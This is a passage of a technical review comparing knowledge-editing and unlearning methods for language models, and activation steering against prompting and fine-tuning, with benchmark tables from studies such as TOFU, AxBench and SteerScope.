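Li and colleagues took 217 questions about the real world from TOFU, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and had the models forget 40 of the answers. The models had learned these facts in their original training. The team also fine-tuned the models on PISTOL's 400 questions about invented sales and employment contracts, then had them forget 20. The scores below are ROUGE-1 recall, another measure of word overlap with the correct answer. Before unlearning, Llama2-7B scored 0.82 and Mistral-7B 0.86 on the real-world facts, and both scored 1.00 on the contracts. In each pair, the first number is the score on the forget set, where lower is better, and the second is the score on the retain set, where higher is better.

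| Method | Llama2, pretrained facts | Llama2, new facts | Mistral, pretrained facts | Mistral, new facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Unlearning* | | | | |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.16 / 0.69 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.27 / 0.76 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 / 0.62 | 0.25 / 0.80 | 0.00 / 0.52 | 0.22 / 0.76 |
| KL minimisation | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.82 / 0.98 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.08 / 0.34 |
| Training on "I don't know" | 0.36 / 0.45 | 0.18 / 0.86 | 0.03 / 0.43 | 0.00 / 0.06 |
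| *Editing* | | | | |
| ROME | 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.02 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 0.00 | not reported | not reported |
| GRACE | 0.65 / 0.82 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 0.82 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.28 / 0.76 | 0.68 / 0.94 | 0.05 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.36 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 / 0.69 | 0.05 / 0.25 | 0.26 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.12 |

Gradient difference is the method OpenUnlearning calls GradDiff. KL minimisation combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. Li and colleagues label the fourth method DPO, after a form of preference training, but the loss in their appendix is that of ordinary training on refusals and the retain set.

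On Llama2's pretrained facts, gradient ascent has a perfect forget score of 0.00, but it also scores 0.00 on the facts it should keep. A model that answered every question with gibberish would get the same two numbers, so they are no evidence that gradient ascent can remove a chosen fact. To take account of this, Li and colleagues calculate

$$S = 1 - \text{forget} + \text{retain}$$

The best possible score is 2. A ruined model scores $1 - 0 + 0 = 1$, and an unchanged model also scores about 1 because it does equally well on both sets. On Llama2's pretrained facts, AlphaEdit scored 1.61, WISE 1.48 and gradient difference 1.32.

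Li and colleagues conclude that editors are strong baselines for unlearning, especially for pretrained knowledge. Their results for Mistral are less favourable to editors. On its pretrained facts, the same formula gives gradient difference 1.52, AlphaEdit 1.40 and WISE 1.08. On Llama2, the gap between AlphaEdit and gradient difference changed with the number of facts to be forgotten. AlphaEdit led by 0.28 with 40 facts, trailed by 0.06 with 60 and led by 0.04 with 80. Li and colleagues give one figure per setting and don't estimate how much it would vary between runs, so small gaps like these can't support a ranking.

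On Llama2, the ranking of the methods reversed for the newly trained contracts. AlphaEdit's retain score fell to 0.25, while gradient difference kept 0.80. With 40 contracts to forget instead of 20, AlphaEdit's retain score was 0.01. Llama2 still scored 0.73 on the real-world questions, so most of the damage was to its knowledge of the contracts. Mistral lost both its knowledge of the contracts and its real-world knowledge.

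Li and colleagues suggest that models may store pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge differently. Another possible reason is that gradient difference trains on the contracts it should keep, whereas AlphaEdit protects a sample of general text that is unlikely to resemble them. To save computing, Li and colleagues also cut the sample that MEMIT and AlphaEdit use to 1,000 items; Lin and colleagues used 100,000 for a similar purpose. Li and colleagues acknowledge that access to the retain set may be unfair to the editors, but it can't explain everything, because gradient ascent had no such access and still kept 0.69 of the contracts on Llama2.

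AlphaEdit held up best when the questions were rephrased. Its forget score on Llama2's pretrained facts rose from 0.08 to 0.14, compared with a rise from 0.30 to 0.42 for gradient difference and from 0.28 to 0.46 for WISE. But its replies were often odd. When asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, the model edited with AlphaEdit answered "204 years ago." Li and colleagues tried to fix this by having the model write a refusal that mentioned the subject of each question, then using that refusal as the new answer. Twenty people rated the replies for trustworthiness from 1 to 5. Even with the tailored refusals, AlphaEdit averaged 2.0, compared with 2.9 for WISE and 2.6 for plain training on "I don't know."

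ROME and MEMIT broke the models when they had to make dozens of separate edits. Because the same refusal can answer many questions, Li and colleagues joined several questions together and treated each group as a single edit. For 80 facts in groups of five, ROME scored 0.05 on forgetting and 0.67 on retention, and MEMIT scored 0.05 and 0.70, both slightly better than gradient difference. With groups of ten, most of the facts remained in place. The team did not adjust the unlearning methods in a comparable way.

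### The same idea on TOFU

Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test with a retrained model as the reference. They used TOFU's largest task, in which Llama-2-7B must forget 20 invented authors, and made one edit for each of the 400 questions. They tried three kinds of new answer: the word "dummy", an incorrect answer, and an avoidant answer, written by GPT-4, that declines the question and then offers an unrelated fact. Besides ROME and WISE, they tested in-context knowledge editing (IKE), which puts the new fact and some examples into the prompt without changing any weights.

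In the table below, a forget quality under 0.05 counts as failure.

| Method | New answer | Forget quality | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | none | 1 | 0.614 |
| ROME | "dummy" | 0.121 | 0.153 |
| ROME | incorrect or avoidant | no score, the model broke down | no score |
| IKE | "dummy" | $5 \times 10^{-20}$ | 0.338 |
| IKE | incorrect | 0.249 | 0.473 |
| IKE | avoidant | $2 \times 10^{-17}$ | 0.452 |
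| WISE | "dummy" | $4 \times 10^{-21}$ | 0.610 |
| WISE | incorrect | $9 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.603 |
| WISE | avoidant | $2 \times 10^{-17}$ | 0.612 |
| Gradient difference | none | $1 \times 10^{-25}$ | 0.589 |
| Training on "I don't know" | refusal | $5 \times 10^{-17}$ | 0.538 |
| Gradient ascent | none | $1 \times 10^{-22}$ | 0.000 |
| KL minimisation | none | $5 \times 10^{-33}$ | 0.000 |

ROME and IKE each passed with one type of answer, and no unlearning baseline did. Hossain and Kagal present this as evidence that editing can make a model forget better than traditional unlearning can, though with a loss of utility.

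The two passes are weaker than they look. ROME's model answered questions about the forgotten authors with "dummy dummy dummy", which no retrained model would do. It passed because forget quality does not measure the text the model writes. The model's utility was also only about a quarter of the reference's. Maini and colleagues had already seen unlearning methods reach high forget quality on large forget sets while ruining the model, so ROME's result is not clearly better than the results of those methods.

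IKE kept more utility, but its new answers helped its forget quality score. Hossain and Kagal tried three kinds of new answer and took the incorrect ones from TOFU's own list of wrong answers. Forget quality depends on the probability the model assigns to the answers on that list, so putting one of them in the prompt directly changes what is being measured. IKE did not come close to passing with either of the other two kinds. It also leaves the old facts in the weights.

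WISE had been one of the best editors in Li and colleagues' tests, but here it removed almost no knowledge. When asked which genre Carmen Montenegro writes in, the edited model still gave the original answer word for word. Hossain and Kagal explain that WISE kept the edits in its side memory while the model generated text from its main memory, so the edits did not affect its answers. The generated answers about other subjects also came from the unedited main memory, which explains the high utility.

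The two studies conflict less than these results suggest. The closest match to TOFU in Li and colleagues' experiments is Llama2 with newly trained facts, and WISE also did badly there, leaving an overlap of 0.68 after 20 edits and 0.81 after 40. It did better on pretrained facts, and it clearly changed the generated text in that test, since people rated the refusals it produced. Both teams ran WISE with the EasyEdit software package. The fault that Hossain and Kagal describe may therefore lie in a version or setting of the software rather than in WISE itself, but neither paper shows which.

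A researcher who used only editing metrics could have missed the failure. In Hossain and Kagal's experiment with avoidant answers, WISE scored 0.88 for reliability and 0.9998 for locality, although the model kept writing the old answers. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a common practice that can inflate such scores. Many editing papers give the model the correct beginning of the new answer and test whether it predicts the next word, so it never has to produce the answer by itself. When Yang and colleagues let three models write freely after 3,000 edits from ZsRE, a standard set of editing questions, WISE succeeded on between 4% and 16% of the edits.

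### Old baselines on both sides

The studies by Li and colleagues and by Hossain and Kagal both relied on the four unlearning methods published with TOFU in 2024. Neither tested NPO, its simplified version SimNPO, or RMU, newer methods that were available by 2025. NPO lowers the probability of an old answer as if a user had rejected it in preference training. *TULIP* (2026) notes that NPO becomes ordinary gradient ascent at one extreme of its settings.

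Gradient difference comes last in OpenUnlearning's published ranking but first when the privacy score is excluded. Li and colleagues did not measure privacy, so gradient difference may have been a reasonable baseline for their purpose, though it would be a poor one for strict unlearning.

The tuning was also uneven. Li and colleagues copied the unlearning methods' learning rates, which control the size of each training step, from the PISTOL paper and mostly used EasyEdit's default settings for the editors. In a further test on Llama3.1-8B, gradient difference left an overlap of 0.97 on the forget set, so it had barely changed the model's answers. A different learning rate might have produced a fairer result. Hossain and Kagal used one saved model from TOFU's creators for each unlearning method instead of rerunning the methods, but they tried several settings for ROME when it broke down.

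Lin and colleagues show how a newer baseline can change a comparison. Their method, ZeroUnlearn, is an editor built for unlearning. It redirects a fact to the token that ends a reply and forces the layer's new output to be at right angles to the old one. The main experiments compared it with four editing baselines but only one unlearning method, gradient ascent. Lin and colleagues added NPO, a newer unlearning method, and the RWKU benchmark during peer review. The scores below measure how much of the original answer Llama-3.2-3B still gives, so lower is better. CounterFact is a set of questions made for testing editors.

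| Test | NPO, changing all weights | ZeroUnlearn |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 16.4 | 0.4 |
| RWKU, level 1 | 35.9 | 35.7 |
| RWKU, level 2 | 35.6 | 35.5 |
| RWKU, level 3 | 37.7 | 34.0 |

ZeroUnlearn beats NPO by a wide margin on the editing dataset, CounterFact, although it also loses more neighbouring knowledge. The two methods score about the same on the first two levels of the unlearning benchmark. Neither forgot much, since both stayed close to the unchanged model's score of between 39 and 40. If Lin and colleagues had reported only the CounterFact results, ZeroUnlearn would have looked far superior to NPO.

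Sources disagree on whether unlearning researchers now use knowledge-editing methods as baselines. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey from July, describes them as widely adopted baselines. But *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), an unlearning paper from May, uses seven unlearning or preference methods and four methods based on prompts or filters as baselines, and no editing methods. One paper can't refute the survey, but it shows that an unlearning paper could still leave editing methods out in 2026.

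### KnowledgeSmith's single equation for both tasks

Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, later published at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, asked how the two approaches differ once both have the same form. They write them as one optimisation problem:

$$\theta' = \arg\min_{\theta'}\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta'; Q^+) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{pres}}(\theta'; Q^-) + \lambda_2 R(\theta', \theta)$$

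Here $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights before and after the change. $Q^+$ contains questions whose answers should change, and $Q^-$ questions whose answers should not. The first term penalises missing the target on $Q^+$, the second penalises changes on $Q^-$, and $R$ keeps the new weights close to the old ones. The coefficients $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the last two terms. Editing and unlearning differ only in the target for $Q^+$, which is a specific new answer in editing and a distribution that favours no answer in unlearning.

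Luo and colleagues arranged knowledge in economics, physics, history and biology into hierarchies, from broad concepts to particular examples. They changed facts at each level in 13 models of one billion to 123 billion parameters, using one to 10,000 training examples. They used AlphaEdit for editing and ReLearn for unlearning, then tested the models with multiple-choice questions on the changed fact, related facts and unrelated knowledge.

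Editing tended to spread too far and unlearning not far enough. In a separate test with open-ended questions, Luo and colleagues found unintended changes to related knowledge in 35% of cases after editing and 15% after unlearning. The changed fact contradicted related ones in 30% of cases after editing and 12% after unlearning. The old knowledge remained in 20% of cases after editing and 35% after unlearning. Editing was better at installing the new answers, with accuracy of up to 50–60% in economics, while unlearning did not exceed about 30%. Unlearning was better at preserving knowledge of other subjects. Luo and colleagues are inconsistent about where editing spreads most. They name the broad concepts in their introduction but the lower levels in their results section.

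Editing was much slower in this comparison, although its supporters often recommend it as lightweight. The editing method AlphaEdit took about six hours to process 1,000 examples on an H100 GPU, while the unlearning method ReLearn took about 12 minutes.

The experiment does not quite match the equation, because Luo and colleagues set up ReLearn to preserve the rewritten fact rather than give a neutral answer. They thought replacing knowledge was closer to real use than erasing it. KnowledgeSmith therefore partly tests an unlearning method at editing, whereas Li and colleagues tested editors at unlearning. This difference may be one reason ReLearn was worse at producing the target answers. Some of the accuracies are also low for questions with four options. After ten examples, editing brought one eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to 25%, the score expected from guessing, compared with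 16.7% for unlearning. Luo and colleagues report similar results with other methods, but they base their main conclusions about both fields on one method from each.

### Fine-tuning as an underestimated editor

Editing research has also used a weak baseline, ordinary fine-tuning. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) showed that, with two small modifications, standard fine-tuning matched or beat specialised editors when there were many facts to change, and did respectably with single facts. Researchers had long considered fine-tuning a poor way to edit facts because it seemed to memorise new answers at the expense of old knowledge.

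Yang and colleagues then looked at the code behind earlier comparisons and found that it trained the model on one fact until the model had learned it, then moved on to the next and never went back. Ordinary fine-tuning passes through the whole dataset several times. They switched a standard fine-tuning baseline to this order and changed nothing else, still training on one example at a time. On 1,000 ZsRE facts, its success rate rose from 75.3% to 99.7% with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and from 41.1% to 100% with Mistral-7B.

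The old procedure failed because later edits overwrote earlier ones. When Yang and colleagues divided the facts into five groups and trained on them in sequence, the model ended with 96% success on the last group but only 51% on the first. Even with the correction, one version of fine-tuning, which trained only on the last token of each answer, still had a success rate near zero.

Training on small batches of facts damaged the model's general abilities less than training on one fact at a time. Yang and colleagues combined this with a search for the best part of the model to change, and compared the result with specialised editing methods on 3,000 ZsRE facts. The table gives the results for Llama 3. Paraphrase success is the share of reworded questions that get the new answer, and general ability is average accuracy on five other tasks, where the unedited model scored 57.3.

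| Method | Edit success (%) | Paraphrase success (%) | General ability (%) | Seconds per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected fine-tuning | 99.0 | 75.8 | 57.0 | 0.27 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 54.7 | 12.3 |
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 25.7 | 9.9 |
| WISE | 4.2 | 3.5 | not reported | 14.4 |

Fine-tuning had the highest edit success in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. AlphaEdit, the best editor in Li and colleagues' study, had only 3.3% edit success on Mistral with ZsRE and badly damaged the model. But MEMIT and AlphaEdit handled reworded prompts better than fine-tuning on CounterFact with Llama 3, until Yang and colleagues gave fine-tuning the same kind of extra training data.

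One possible objection is that the new procedure makes the task easier. Facts change over time, and an editor such as AlphaEdit can add a new one without returning to the old ones, whereas the corrected fine-tuning has to keep earlier edits and train on them again. Yang and colleagues reply that edits rarely arrive strictly one by one, and that retraining on the whole collection takes little compute. Their comparison may also favour fine-tuning, because they chose where to apply it after testing 160 locations in the Llama 3 model on ZsRE facts. But that search can't explain the jump from 75.3% to 99.7%, which came earlier, from changing the training order alone.

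Neither Li and colleagues nor Hossain and Kagal tested this corrected fine-tuning with refusals as the new answers. Lin and colleagues tested fine-tuning in *ZeroUnlearn*, but they used a version from 2020, which wiped out neighbouring knowledge when they changed 1,000 CounterFact facts. The closest Li and colleagues came was an unlearning baseline that trains on "I don't know" and the retain set. On facts newly trained into Llama2, it had the highest combined score of the nine methods, 1.68, compared with 1.20 for AlphaEdit.

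## Activation steering tested against prompting and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning was considered a poor way to edit a model's knowledge until someone ran it properly and it beat the specialised methods. Prompting, or giving the model a written instruction, is an even simpler alternative to activation steering. It needs no training and no access to the model's activations, so a steering method that performs worse than prompting needs some other justification.

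*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) and *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024), which share some authors, both criticised the evidence for steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) summarises their complaint as being that existing benchmarks covered only a few methods and tested them at toy scale. The tests also varied from paper to paper. Some papers looked only at how a model continued a fixed opening, while others, including *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024), used a limited set of tasks. Bhalla and colleagues did report that intervening on activations can make the text less coherent, an effect that later benchmarks measured more fully.

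### AxBench: 500 concepts and three scores

Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare steering, prompting and fine-tuning in one experiment. They took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features inside language models. Some are narrow, such as "error messages related to system calls and file operations". For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included the concept and the model under test wrote 72 ordinary ones, for a total of 144 training examples. The team tested Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, open models from Google with about two and nine billion parameters, and steered each at two different layers. A method succeeded if it brought the concept into answers to everyday instructions without spoiling the answers.

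The simplest steering method in the test is the difference of means. It averages the activations over each set of examples and subtracts one average from the other:

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

$H^+$ contains the activations from responses with the concept, and $H^-$ contains those from responses without it. The method then steers with $\alpha w$, where $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Turner and colleagues steered the same way with "Love" and "Hate", but they used one example on each side, while this method uses 72.

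Another method uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that splits activations into many features. Researchers developed SAEs mainly to interpret models. To steer with one, Wu and colleagues added the direction of the feature whose label named the concept. They also proposed ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction both to detect the concept and to produce it.

The main alternatives to steering were prompting, LoRA and LoReFT. For prompting, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write an instruction to include the concept, which they placed before the user's request. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small addition to the weights. LoReFT keeps the weights fixed and trains a small change to the activations, but they counted it as fine-tuning.

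GPT-4o-mini then judged each answer. It gave 0, 1 or 2 points for how well the answer included the concept ($c$), how relevant it was to the instruction ($r$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

If any of the three scores is zero, so is the overall score. In *Steering LLMs?*, a later study that used AxBench, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report two answers that show the effect. When they steered a model towards alcohol and asked for the French for "good evening", it correctly answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. The judge gave it 2 for concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency, so the overall score was $3 / (\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} + 1) = 1.5$. When they steered the model towards China and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, it wrote a guide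 to Beijing. This answer also received 2 for concept and 1 for fluency, but 0 for relevance, so its overall score was 0, whereas an ordinary average would have been 1.

Steering has a strength setting, which the other methods lack. Wu and colleagues generated answers to ten instructions for each concept at 14 strengths. They picked the best strength on five of the instructions and calculated the final score on the other five.

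### Prompting first, sparse autoencoders far behind

The table shows the main results. The columns for the two models give averages over the two layers. The last column gives results from a separate test of how well each method detects whether a text contains the concept, measured by AUC, where 0.5 again means guessing.

| Method | Steering, 2B model | Steering, 9B model | Steering, average (0–2) | Detection (AUC) |
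|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE, feature chosen by label | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, feature chosen with training data | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.098 | 0.940 |

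Prompting had the highest average score, though it was less than half of the available points. Prompting and LoReFT tied on the 2B model, so nearly all of prompting's lead came from the 9B model. Larger models tend to be better at following instructions, so a comparison using only small models could easily have failed to show the gap. Full fine-tuning scored 0.676, but to save computing the team ran it only on the 2B model and for 20 concepts.

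The comparison was unequal in ways that favoured different methods. Steering methods could use the judge's scores to choose a strength for each concept, while prompting and fine-tuning had one attempt. Prompting, however, used instructions written by a stronger model and none of the 144 training examples.

The methods ranked very differently on detection. The difference of means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 scored highest, with no statistically significant difference between them. The linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, learned a direction that was nearly the best for recognising a concept but nearly the worst for making the model produce it. Choosing SAE features with the training data instead of by label raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. A researcher who chose steering directions by their detection scores could therefore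 choose badly.

Even a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914 on detection, well above the SAE features chosen by label. Wu and colleagues point out that this baseline exploits statistical quirks in machine-written text. The same quirks may partly explain other methods' high detection scores.

### Sparse autoencoders with better labels

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the labels might partly explain the poor SAE results. Language models generated Neuronpedia's labels based on what activated each feature, and the labels often describe particular words rather than broader ideas. If a label is wrong, steering with that feature will produce the wrong concept, even if the steering itself works well.

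Jørgensen and Hansen tried labelling SAE features using human judgements. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag questions with topics such as "baseball". For each post, they calculated the share of tokens on which a feature was active, and predicted a tag when this share passed a threshold. They labelled a feature with a tag if these predictions agreed well with the users' tags. They dropped tags that appeared on fewer than 50 posts, discarded features with little measured influence on the model's output, and kept the 50 best feature-label pairs.

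With these features, Gemma-2-9B came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several forums and far exceeded the SAE score that Wu and colleagues had reported, but it stayed below prompting. The gap between SAE steering and prompting mostly closed on the concept score alone, which suggests that the features produced the right topics but damaged the answers in other ways. The method worked at layer 17 as well as at layer 32, where the team had tuned it. The team got poor results when they tried to steer Llama-3.1-8B with a different set of SAEs.

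The two papers disagree about how AxBench chose its steering strength. According to Jørgensen and Hansen, Wu and colleagues used one value for all features, whereas they themselves tuned it for each feature. But Wu and colleagues write that they chose the strength independently for every method and every concept, and they plot how often each value was best. Individual tuning therefore can't explain the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen did tune more thoroughly, with 20 instructions per feature instead of 10. Still, when they tested 100 random features with the original Neuronpedia labels, the scores were about as low as in AxBench, so the choice of features and labels probably explains most of the improvement.

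The comparison with LoRA is uncertain because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench instead of running LoRA on their own labels. Topics such as "baseball" are easier to bring into an answer than many of Neuronpedia's labels. Prompting also scored higher on these topics, so LoRA might have as well. Selection also matters, because Wu and colleagues began with a sample of concepts and tested whether each method could produce them, while Jørgensen and Hansen searched for the features that best matched a label. Their result shows that an SAE contains some features that steer well, but someone who needs a particular concept may not find it among them.

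They also argue that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers trained these models to follow instructions. But for anyone who wants to control a chatbot, that training is a reason to prefer prompting, and there seems to be little reason for a benchmark to ignore it. Jørgensen and Hansen largely accept this. They describe steering with features as controlled damage to a model and expect it to be less useful in production. They value it as a way to check an interpretation. If steering with a feature labelled "dinosaur" makes a model write about dinosaurs, the label is probably right. Prompting can't provide that check, so it doesn't compete with steering for this purpose.

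Their examples also raise doubts about the judge. When they steered a model towards Spain, it wrote a code comment in Spanish, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept. A feature labelled "cavalry" made the model insert a horse into a sentence about a chicken, which also scored 0. In a small trial, Danish students tended to be more generous than the judge on some scores, but showed no clear bias in favour of one method.

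### A-PSR and the imitation of prompting

If prompting works better, a steering method could try to copy it. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, start from the observation that an instruction works by changing a model's activations. They had a model write an answer under an instruction, then ran the same answer through the model without the instruction. The difference between the two sets of activations is what the instruction contributed at each token.

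These contributions were very uneven. The instruction changed some tokens strongly and others hardly at all. In examples where a model was to flatter the user, the change was large at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could have turned either way. Most steering methods instead add the same vector with the same strength at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte let the strength depend on the activation itself:

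$$h' = h + \alpha\, \max(0,\; a^\top h + b)\, z$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is the overall strength. The vector $a$ and the number $b$ act as a small detector that sets the strength for each token. If $a^\top h + b$ is $-0.4$ at one token, the maximum is zero and the method does not change $h$. If it is $1.5$ at the start of the next sentence, the method adds $1.5\,\alpha z$.

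A-PSR applies this formula at every layer of the model. Training adjusts the vectors and detectors so that the steered activations resemble those the prompt would have produced. On one model and one trait, flattery, A-PSR's activations from layer 10 onwards were closer to the original prompt's than the activations produced by other prompts asking for the same behaviour.

A-PSR beat prompting on both models in the layer 20 parts of AxBench. The table compares A-PSR's scores with those of some other methods.

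| Method | 2B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Constant vectors at all layers, trained to imitate prompting | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |

HyperSteer, a 2025 network that generates a steering vector from a description of the concept, passed prompting here by a small margin before A-PSR did. Varying the steering strength does not account for most of A-PSR's success. When Heyman and Vandeputte trained constant vectors at all layers to imitate a prompt, the vectors came close to prompting and, on the 2B model, exceeded it. Letting the strength vary added 0.088 on the smaller model and 0.067 on the larger.

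Heyman and Vandeputte looked at the three scores that make up the total. A-PSR's advantage came from including the concept more fully, but on the 2B model its answers were noticeably less relevant to the question.

The ranking changed on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys formatting instructions, such as writing in lower case or answering in Hindi. The version of A-PSR that did best on AxBench had an average accuracy of 49% to 71% on four models, compared with 62% to 86% for prompting, and was behind on all four. Some of these instructions contain a number, such as how many sections to write, which a single steering vector cannot express. Others seem to need more than one direction in the activations. A second version, trained only to make the right answer more probable, did better and narrowly beat prompting on one model. Without the instructions that contain numbers or other details,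 the second version beat prompting on three of the four models.

Combining prompting with steering worked better than either alone. Using a prompt instruction together with a single-layer version of the same steering method raised accuracy to between 83% and 93%, but coherence fell by up to six points out of 100. A benchmark that only compares prompting against steering would not have shown the gain in accuracy.

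### SteerScope and the cost of a strong effect

AxBench checks whether a steered answer is relevant and fluent, but not whether the model has become worse at arithmetic or easier to misuse. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests for such damage with SteerScope, a benchmark that covers 23 methods on the same two Gemma models. Of its 15 metrics, one measures the intended effect, 11 measure side effects, and three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training data. Other recent benchmarks are narrower. SteeringSafety, for example, measures how steering one behaviour disturbs others that matter for safety.

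The 11 side effects include relevance, fluency, general knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness, harmful answers to adversarial prompts and refusals of harmless ones. Yang and colleagues express every metric so that higher is better, then average the losses:

$$\text{Side effects} = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} \frac{x_j(0) - x_j(\alpha)}{s_j}$$

Here $x_j(0)$ is the original model's result on metric $j$, $x_j(\alpha)$ is the result at steering strength $\alpha$, and $s_j$ is the length of the metric's scale. For example, if fluency falls from 1.9 to 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 2, that metric contributes a loss of 0.1 to the average.

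A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with average side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. It beat prompting on AxBench's combined score, but no activation steering method, at any strength tested, had a stronger effect than prompting without also having greater side effects.

The table below shows the trade-off in part of SteerScope's results, for the 2B model, 50 concepts and English instructions. Gains and losses are on scales from 0 to 2. The last column gives the share of the improvement in AxBench's combined score that remained when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

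| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 79% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 66% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

Compared with prompting, A-PSR gained about 0.36 more on the concept and lost about 0.37 more on relevance, so which method is better depends on how much someone values each. The difference of means was worse than prompting in every column.

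AxBench's formula can favour such a method because an answer without the concept scores zero. Suppose a prompted model includes the concept in half of its answers and always gets full marks for relevance and fluency. Half of its answers score 2 and half score 0, so its average is 1. Suppose a steered model always includes the concept but strays from the question, scoring 2 for concept, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency. Each of its answers scores $3 / (\frac{1}{2} + 1 + \frac{1}{2}) = 1.5$. The steered model scores higher on AxBench, but a measure of side effects favours the prompted one. An unchanged model would have no side effects but would score close to zero on AxBench.

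Giving all 11 side effects equal weight is also a choice, and Yang and colleagues tested how much it mattered. They drew a million random sets of weights and checked, for each, whether any other method had both a stronger effect and lower side effects than prompting. When all sets of weights were equally likely, more than 99.8% of them yielded no such method on either model. When the weights concentrated on a few metrics, that figure fell to about 89% on the 2B model and 92% on the 9B model. A developer who cares about mathematics and little else might therefore find a steering method that beats prompting on both counts.

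SteerScope's ranking of prompting has limits. Increasing the strength of a steering method can produce stronger effects than the prompts Yang and colleagues tested. They tried two ways of writing the prompt, each at a single setting, and did not look for stronger wording. They also applied each steering strength to all concepts and averaged the results, whereas Wu and colleagues had chosen a strength for each concept, which helps methods whose best setting varies between concepts.

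The test doesn't cover some of the reasons for wanting steering. Heyman and Vandeputte mention that a user can override an instruction with a prompt injection attack, text written to make the model disregard what it was told. None of SteerScope's 15 metrics measures how easily a user can cancel the intended effect, and prompting might lose its lead on a test that did.

Both benchmarks use GPT-4o-mini as a judge, so a fault in it would affect both. Yang and colleagues rely on a check from AxBench in which five people each rated 30 steered answers. The correlation between the judge's scores and the people's was 0.58, about the same as the 0.57 between one person and another. The judge is therefore roughly as good as a single human rater, but the people did not agree closely with each other. SteerScope's tests of knowledge, mathematics and bias don't depend on this judge.

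SteerScope also did not advance the argument about SAEs. Its two SAE methods came from AxBench, and none of its 23 methods used the features that Jørgensen and Hansen labelled with Stack Exchange tags.

### Steering and weight updates as one kind of change

AxBench classifies LoReFT as a fine-tuning method, while SteerScope classifies it as a steering method. Wu and colleagues wrote that steering was far behind prompting and fine-tuning, but if LoReFT counts as steering, a steering method beat LoRA on both models and slightly beat full fine-tuning on the smaller one.

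The mathematics makes the boundary hard to draw. Xu and colleagues, as described earlier, write steering and fine-tuning as versions of one equation. The smallest possible LoRA update adds the product of two vectors, $u a^\top$, to a weight matrix $W$. For an input $h$ this gives

$$(W + u a^\top)\, h = W h + (a^\top h)\, u$$

The model's ordinary output is $Wh$, and the update adds the fixed direction $u$ with strength $a^\top h$, which depends on the input. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) describes such an update as a steering vector with a variable weight. A-PSR's formula has almost the same form, but a threshold keeps the strength from becoming negative. So a method that its inventors call steering can be closer to LoRA than to the difference of means.

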